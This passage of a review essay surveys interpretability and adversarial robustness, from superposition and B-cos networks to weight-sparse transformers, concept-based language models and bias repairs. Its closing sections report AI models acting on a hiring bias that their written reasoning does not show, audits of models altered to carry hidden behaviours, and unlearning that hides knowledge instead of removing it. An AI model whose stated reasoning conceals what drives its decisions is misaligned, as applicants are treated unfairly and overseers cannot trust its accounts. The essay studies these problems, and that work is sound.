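Tsipras and colleagues prove that in some cases no method can avoid this loss. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong input, also +1 or −1, matches it 95% of the time. There are also many weak inputs, say 10,000, each with an average of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the weak inputs has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts each weak input by 0.06 away from the label, their mean centres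 on −0.03 and has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't flip the strong input. A classifier that uses only the strong input is therefore right 95% of the time with or without an attacker. Any classifier that is right 99% of the time without an attacker is right at most 19% of the time with one, however much data it was trained on.

Real photographs may be less extreme. Adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, and lowered it only as the data grew. Some of the lost accuracy may also matter little. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that high accuracy on familiar data often relies on shortcuts that fail on other data, so a method that discourages shortcuts will look worse on a standard test.

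An average can also hide poor results for some groups of data. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a review, describes research in which adversarial training caused severe disparities in accuracy and robustness between groups.

### Features that share neurons

A recent explanation for why robust networks are easier to read is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction in the space of neuron activity, so some of these directions have to overlap. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 unrelated features. An attacker who raises each of the 50 by 0.2 raises the reading for "dog" by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, without adding anything that looks like a dog.

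Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on tiny networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack in more of them, which generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced this packing, known as superposition. In this account, a neuron that stands for one thing is easier to read and harder to exploit, but a network without superposition can hold fewer features, which would explain the lost accuracy.

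The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, because nobody can count their features or control how those features overlap. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activity using a small number of features. These did better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, which is expected if those versions had less superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the suggestion that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples as a broader interpretation of such results.

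Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue more narrowly, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only possible cause. In their artificial task, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the network had as many dimensions as classes. They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and forced the last step through a narrow layer. With two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlap between classes predicted how an attack would change the scores of the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16.

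In the same study, weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps a network's weights small, compressed the classes into fewer dimensions and raised the same correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. A constraint that makes a network simpler in one sense may therefore make it easier to attack.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, arguing that networks assign far too wide a range of images to each class. Images that CLIP matched with "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise to people. More robust networks assigned a narrower range of images to each class.

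### Whether a readable gradient helps a reader

The link between robustness and readable gradients is well supported. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites work showing that robust models tend to have readable gradients, and that training for such gradients directly can increase robustness. But a gradient is "readable" in this sense if it looks like the object. If it traces the outline of a dog, a person learns that the network responds to the outline, but may still not know why it chose one breed over another. The gradient could also trace a shortcut just as clearly.

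Some of the evidence is partly circular. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a clear correlation between robustness and interpretability, but one of its measures of interpretability is the number of steps an attacker needs to reduce accuracy to 40%.

The gradient of an ordinary network can also mislead. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can change such gradients arbitrarily without affecting the network's loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function of the image to every class's score. The probabilities stay the same because they depend only on differences between scores, but the gradient of each score can be made to look like anything. This doesn't work on the gradient of the loss, which is what Tsipras and colleagues plotted.

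Readable gradients may also weaken privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* finds that more robust models leak more to attacks that reconstruct private training data. This is probably because an attacker can use gradients that resemble the data to reconstruct it.

None of these studies asked people to use gradients to predict a network's output or find faults in the network. The gradients' readability seems to be a by-product of robustness, and its usefulness to people is mostly untested.

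### Marking the inputs to ignore

A gradient penalty can help without anybody reading the gradient, if an expert knows which inputs shouldn't matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added this term to the usual loss:

λ₁ Σ (Aₙd × gradient at input d of case n)²

Aₙd is 1 if the expert marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient here is of the log-probabilities, summed over the classes.

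To test it, they added a shortcut to a set of handwritten digit images by putting a small grey square in a random corner of each one. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25 × the digit, so every 3 had a shade of 180 and every 7 a shade of 80. In the test images, the shade was random.

| Network | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| No squares in the data | 96% |
| Squares, no penalty | 55% |
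| Squares, with the penalty on marked squares | about 96% |

The second network was right on 99.6% of its training images, so the developer would have seen no sign of a problem during training. For the same reason, a developer can't choose λ₁ by accuracy on held-out images that contain the same shortcut. This problem also made the repaired asthma model look worse on old records. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ₁ until the new term is about as large as the prediction loss.

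They also tried a version for cases where nobody knows the shortcut. It trains a network, then trains another with a penalty on the inputs the first relied on most, and repeats the process. An expert then chooses among the networks. The second network matched the accuracy reached without the squares, but in some cases the last networks went back to using them.

This is good evidence that constraining a model's reasons can make it more reliable under distribution shift. But a grey square is easy to mark, and Ross and colleagues concede that experts may struggle to mark inputs that mean nothing to them individually, such as pixels.

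### Building the constraint into the network

Other researchers changed the form of the network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a linear formula and let its coefficients vary with the input:

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

Each hᵢ is an input or a learned concept, and a deep network supplies the coefficients θᵢ. Without a constraint, the coefficients can be misleading. For example, the function x² has this form, with x as both the coefficient and the input. At x = 3 the coefficient is 3, which suggests that raising x by 0.1 would add 0.3, but it adds 0.61. Training therefore penalises the gap between the coefficients and the gradient. Here the gradient is 6, so the gap is 3.

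The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. On handwritten digits, the network's accuracy was 99.11% without it and 98.7% with the strongest version. On COMPAS data, the network scored 82.0%, against 78.5% for logistic regression. These figures aren't comparable with the rule lists' 66%, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used COMPAS risk scores as the labels and removed people whose label differed from that of most people with identical inputs.

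Small changes to the input altered these networks' explanations much less than those of LIME or SHAP. But this only tests the explanations, and a network with stable coefficients can still be easy to fool. People also can't follow how the deep network arrives at the coefficients.

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the basic calculation of each neuron. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. A B-cos neuron computes

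‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × the sign of cos(x, w)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and cos(x, w) measures how closely its direction matches that of the weights. Take an input of length 10. If it points the same way as the weights, the output is 10. At an angle of 60 degrees, the output is 5 when B is 1, as for an ordinary neuron with weights of length 1, but 2.5 when B is 2. The network can produce a large output only if its weights resemble the input, so the weights come to look like the objects.

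For each image x, the layers also multiply together into a single set of weights, W(x), and the output is exactly W(x) times x. To test whether these weights identified the right part of an image, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs in a grid and checked which one each class's explanation highlighted. The B-cos explanations were nearly perfect at this, and better than any post-hoc method the researchers tried on ordinary networks.

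The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Design | Ordinary | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Longer training brought the B-cos DenseNet up to 74.4%, but the ordinary DenseNet didn't get the extra training. The B-cos networks also took up to 60% more computing time. Developers no longer have to train them from scratch, since *B-cos LM* (2025) describes a method that converts existing networks and takes less computation. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends the design to graph data.

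Some neurons in the B-cos DenseNet responded mainly to watermarks, a possible shortcut that a developer could see and investigate. But W(x) changes with the image, so while it accounts for the score, it doesn't reliably predict how changing a pixel would affect that score. Böhle and colleagues' main tests measured accuracy and explanation quality, not resistance to attack.

Other interpretable designs don't resist attack by themselves. *Birds look like cars* (2025) reviews work in which small changes to the input fooled prototype networks and concept bottleneck models. Researchers proposed defending both with adversarial training, which they also use for black boxes.

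## Language models built to be readable

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Readable designs are harder to apply to language models than to models that identify birds or read mammograms, because one language model handles thousands of tasks and nobody can list every concept it will need. Some developers limit the number of connections in the model so that people can trace them. Others make the model base its predictions on a large set of named concepts.

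Nearly all these models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while neurons combine the numbers for a single token.

### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every neuron takes input from every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers that could use only a few of these connections. The models resemble GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the algorithm kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The number of weights kept usually fell over the first half of training. In the sparsest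 models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers left one part of the model dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. People can read this table directly, and it stores common token pairs so that the sparse weights don't need to.

To find out which weights do a particular job, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers. In one, the model has to decide whether a piece of quoted text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit is a set of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, joined by edges, which are the non-zero weights between them. The search gives every node a switch and trains the switches to minimise

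task loss + C × number of nodes left on

A node that is off stays at its average value over the training data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The target loss for the search was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86%.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there to the end of the text.

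Attention heads weight earlier tokens in proportion to e^score. If the opening quotation mark has a score of 5 and eight other tokens have scores of 0, the mark gets 148/(148 + 8), or 95%, of the weight. If the second neuron's signal is +1 for a double mark, the head writes about +0.95, which raises the score of the closing double mark. For a single mark, it writes about −0.95, which lowers that score.

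This circuit could still do the task when the researchers switched off the rest of the model, and the model failed when they switched off only the circuit. But the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, 32 of them outside the circuit, and a complete understanding of these components would have to explain those too. Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

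### What sparsity costs

For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

The larger drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. An EBM usually gives up little accuracy, but a sparse language model built with a normal amount of computation would be far weaker than a dense one. Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable models.

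OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests either making training more efficient or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues tried the second approach by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a simple translator between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. In this arrangement, the sparse model is only a post-hoc explanation of the dense one.

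### Whether a circuit shows what the model does

Reading a circuit helped the researchers find a weakness in the model. The circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is from an average over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that certain harmless-looking changes to the text would distort this average, and the full model made the mistakes they expected. One of the changes also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the value of reading circuits than most in this field, because the researchers correctly predicted mistakes on new inputs. However, they tested only their understanding of the model, not a repair.

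The method takes a lot of work. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each one. The main channels of the list circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on short stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the circuits looked sensible. Drori then searched for a circuit with no sensible purpose, one that would continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about ten nodes.

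Another of Drori's tests used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The largest model got 89% of these right, and 81% when both names had the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times using only sentences with one male and one female name. Of the 77 circuits that were accurate enough on those sentences, many were wrong almost every time when both names had the same gender. They had presumably learned to pick the pronoun that didn't fit the second name. Someone reading one of these circuits would conclude that the model relied on this shortcut, but the model's own answers show that it didn't.

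Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. A search that may switch off thousands of nodes can create a new mechanism instead of finding the one the model uses. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues held them at their average values, which may give more faithful but larger circuits. The weights of a sparse model are interpretable by design, but a circuit extracted from it is a simplification made afterwards, so it needs testing like any other post-hoc explanation.

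### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by not choosing a task. They deleted a single weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules to describe those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". To test a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule applied:

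recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost none of the lost performance. Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and deleting the weight raises it to 2.3410. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies might lower the loss to 2.3401, a recovery of 90%, while restoring it only everywhere else might lower the loss to 2.3409, a recovery of 10%. A rule passes if recovery is at least 75% where it applies and at most 25% elsewhere, and if it applies to no more than half of all tokens.

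The table shows the share of non-zero weights with a rule that passed on new text. The last column counts only weights whose rule passed reliably across ten text samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

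Drori's two models are the fairest to compare because they share a design and training data. Sparsity raised the share of readable weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. An abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the results of the less demanding test.

Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the stricter test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most parameters of a sparse model have an explanation, but they are counting the 98–99% that are zero. Their rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so weights with a more abstract role would fail even if somebody could explain them. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

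### Large weights that do nothing useful

Many of a dense model's weights are side effects of compression, which is partly why so few are readable. Anthropic researchers measured this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Its residual stream has 256 numbers, but its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so the tokens have to share dimensions. This sharing is the superposition that may also make image classifiers easy to attack.

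Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts that "E" comes next. But the strongest direct connection from the last token, "IN", favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it, but someone interpreting the model by its largest weights would find it first.

The researchers wrote out the direct effect of every token and feature on every other one, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. Removing the 70% with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1, which lowers that probability by about 10%. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, 17 times the model's original number of parameters.

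Forcing weights to zero during training avoids these accidental connections. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this the big advantage of his team's method, but says it comes at "a terrible cost" in training.

### Ordinary neurons may be more readable than researchers thought

These designs are less useful if people can interpret ordinary models. In 2023, a project at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he counts positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main function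 and another 7% have two related functions. He and his colleagues don't yet understand 2–4%.

Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and notes that the percentage depends on how weak an activation one still considers and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages. He considers this a natural extension of one idea, but a stricter judge might count several jobs. He also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image network in which researchers first described it. If he is right about networks in general, that would also undermine the theory that superposition causes adversarial examples.

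Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by studying what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards "John" (John the Ripper and the Gospel of John). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

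Other work tests how few neurons a model needs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, though the task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text.

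*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

Somebody could know what each of the 286,000 neurons means and still be unable to follow how they produce one token. This matters more than whether 90% is the right figure. By the standard used for scorecards and EBMs, a large language model with readable neurons is still a black box. Readable neurons can help with narrower questions, such as whether the model uses an applicant's gender, for which most of the neurons may be irrelevant.

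### Language models with named concepts

In 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues presented CB-LLM, which adds a layer of named concepts to an existing language model. When it classifies text, its final step uses only the concept scores, and its accuracy was close to that of ordinary models. Writing text requires more than a fixed list of concepts, so the text-generating version also has unnamed neurons, and training discourages them from carrying information about the named concepts. The developers used the concepts to detect harmful requests and steer the model's replies. These experiments tested safety rather than bias between groups.

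The company Guide Labs took the idea much further with Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, explains how the company built it. Automated labelling of millions of documents produced a list of more than 33,000 concepts. A transformer processes the text, and a concept module then splits its output into known concepts, unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and a remainder. The score of each possible token is an exact sum:

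score = known concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose these three parts add 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 to a token's score, and 1.2 of the first part's 2.0 comes from one concept. Suppressing that concept lowers the score from 4.0 to 2.8. The token's odds against another token that doesn't depend on the concept fall to e^−1.2, or about 30%, of what they were. The developer can make this change without retraining the model.

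As in concept models for images, people can't follow how the transformer arrives at the concept scores. The unnamed concepts and the remainder also let information bypass the named concepts, as happens in some of those image models, and leakage could affect the named scores as well. Guide Labs reports that larger models send more of their prediction through concepts and less through the remainder. That is encouraging, but the share sent through concepts includes the unnamed ones unless they are measured separately.

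On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size. If those models averaged 60 points, Steerling would have scored at least about 54. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so interpretability may not account for the whole gap. Steerling also differs from most language models by learning to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

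Guide Labs ran a better-controlled comparison on smaller models, training two kinds of transformer with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computing power. The module raised loss by a small amount that did not grow with scale. But nobody trained a version of Steerling-8B without the module. Extrapolating from the small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss to within 0.11, which is about an 11% difference in the typical probability of the right token, so a modest increase in loss at that size could go unnoticed.

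The report has sections on attribution, steering, scaling and benchmarks, but none on bias between groups or reliability on changed data. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs describes a repair in which the developer identifies the concepts behind a harmful output and then suppresses them. The company demonstrates this on a prompt that had led the model to give dangerous instructions. One demonstration can't show how often the repair works or what else it changes.

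### Repairing bias in ordinary language models

Researchers have removed bias from ordinary language models by changing their internals. Samuel Marks and colleagues used a small dense model to tell the biographies of nurses from those of professors. They deliberately trained the classifier on data in which every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man, so it could succeed by learning gender.

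They used sparse autoencoders to rewrite the model's activity x as a sum of features:

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is the direction of a feature, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the features miss. The researchers found the features that affected the classifier most, looked at the text that activated each one, and switched off those that seemed to concern gender instead of profession.

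They then tested the classifier on biographies in which men and women were equally common in both professions. Before the repair, it identified the right profession 62% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time. Afterwards, its accuracy was about 88%, and its answers matched gender 54% of the time, where 50% is chance. Retraining the classifier with the features still switched off raised its accuracy to 93%. Switching off neurons instead of features worked much less well, though the test used a small model from 2023 rather than one of the newer models that Cammarata studied.

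The benefit here came from reading the model and repairing it, which worked without data that separated gender from profession. A hospital whose records contain only treated asthmatics similarly lacks data that separates the effect of asthma from the effect of treatment. But the model was not interpretable by design, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had built the shortcut themselves.

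In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks studied a more realistic problem, asking language models to decide which job applicants to interview from CVs that suggested different races and genders. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed its bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the bias came back. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white applicants and women over men, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

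To remove the bias, they found the direction in the model's activity that best separated the groups in a simple artificial dataset. They then moved every applicant to the same point along it:

x′ = x − (x·v)v + mv

Here v is the direction, with length 1, and m is a neutral value between the groups. If one group averages 2 along the direction and the other averages −1, every applicant's value along it is set to 0.5, and the rest of x stays the same.

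| | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | up to 12 points |
| After the edit, typical | under 1 point |
| After the edit, largest | under 2.5 points |

The edited models did almost as well as before on general tests. The researchers made the edits without interpreting the models. They only needed to know which characteristic to remove, and to have examples of it and access to the model's internals. If people can use a commercial model only through a website or an API, only the company can make this kind of edit.

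### Whether the design adds anything

A concept model could make this kind of repair easier, because the developer doesn't have to search for a direction if Steerling-8B has a concept for gender. But deleting gender-related concepts did little for the image classifiers that Tong and colleagues tested, because many other concepts also carried information about gender. A model with 33,000 named concepts, plus unnamed ones, has even more concepts that could carry it.

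So far, the measured improvements in fairness come from ordinary models that researchers repaired afterwards. This doesn't show that repairs work better than a readable design, because none of these studies compared the two. Researchers could use the hiring test to compare them. They could run the same CVs through Steerling-8B with its race and gender concepts suppressed, and through an ordinary model with the corresponding directions edited, then measure which had the smaller gap and which kept more of its ability.

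Readable internals might help most in finding faults that nobody suspects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used ordinary neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

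They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A repair for bias could fail in the same way. A model might treat applicants equally in every test its developer runs, but still hold information about race or gender and use it when a prompt differs enough from those tests.
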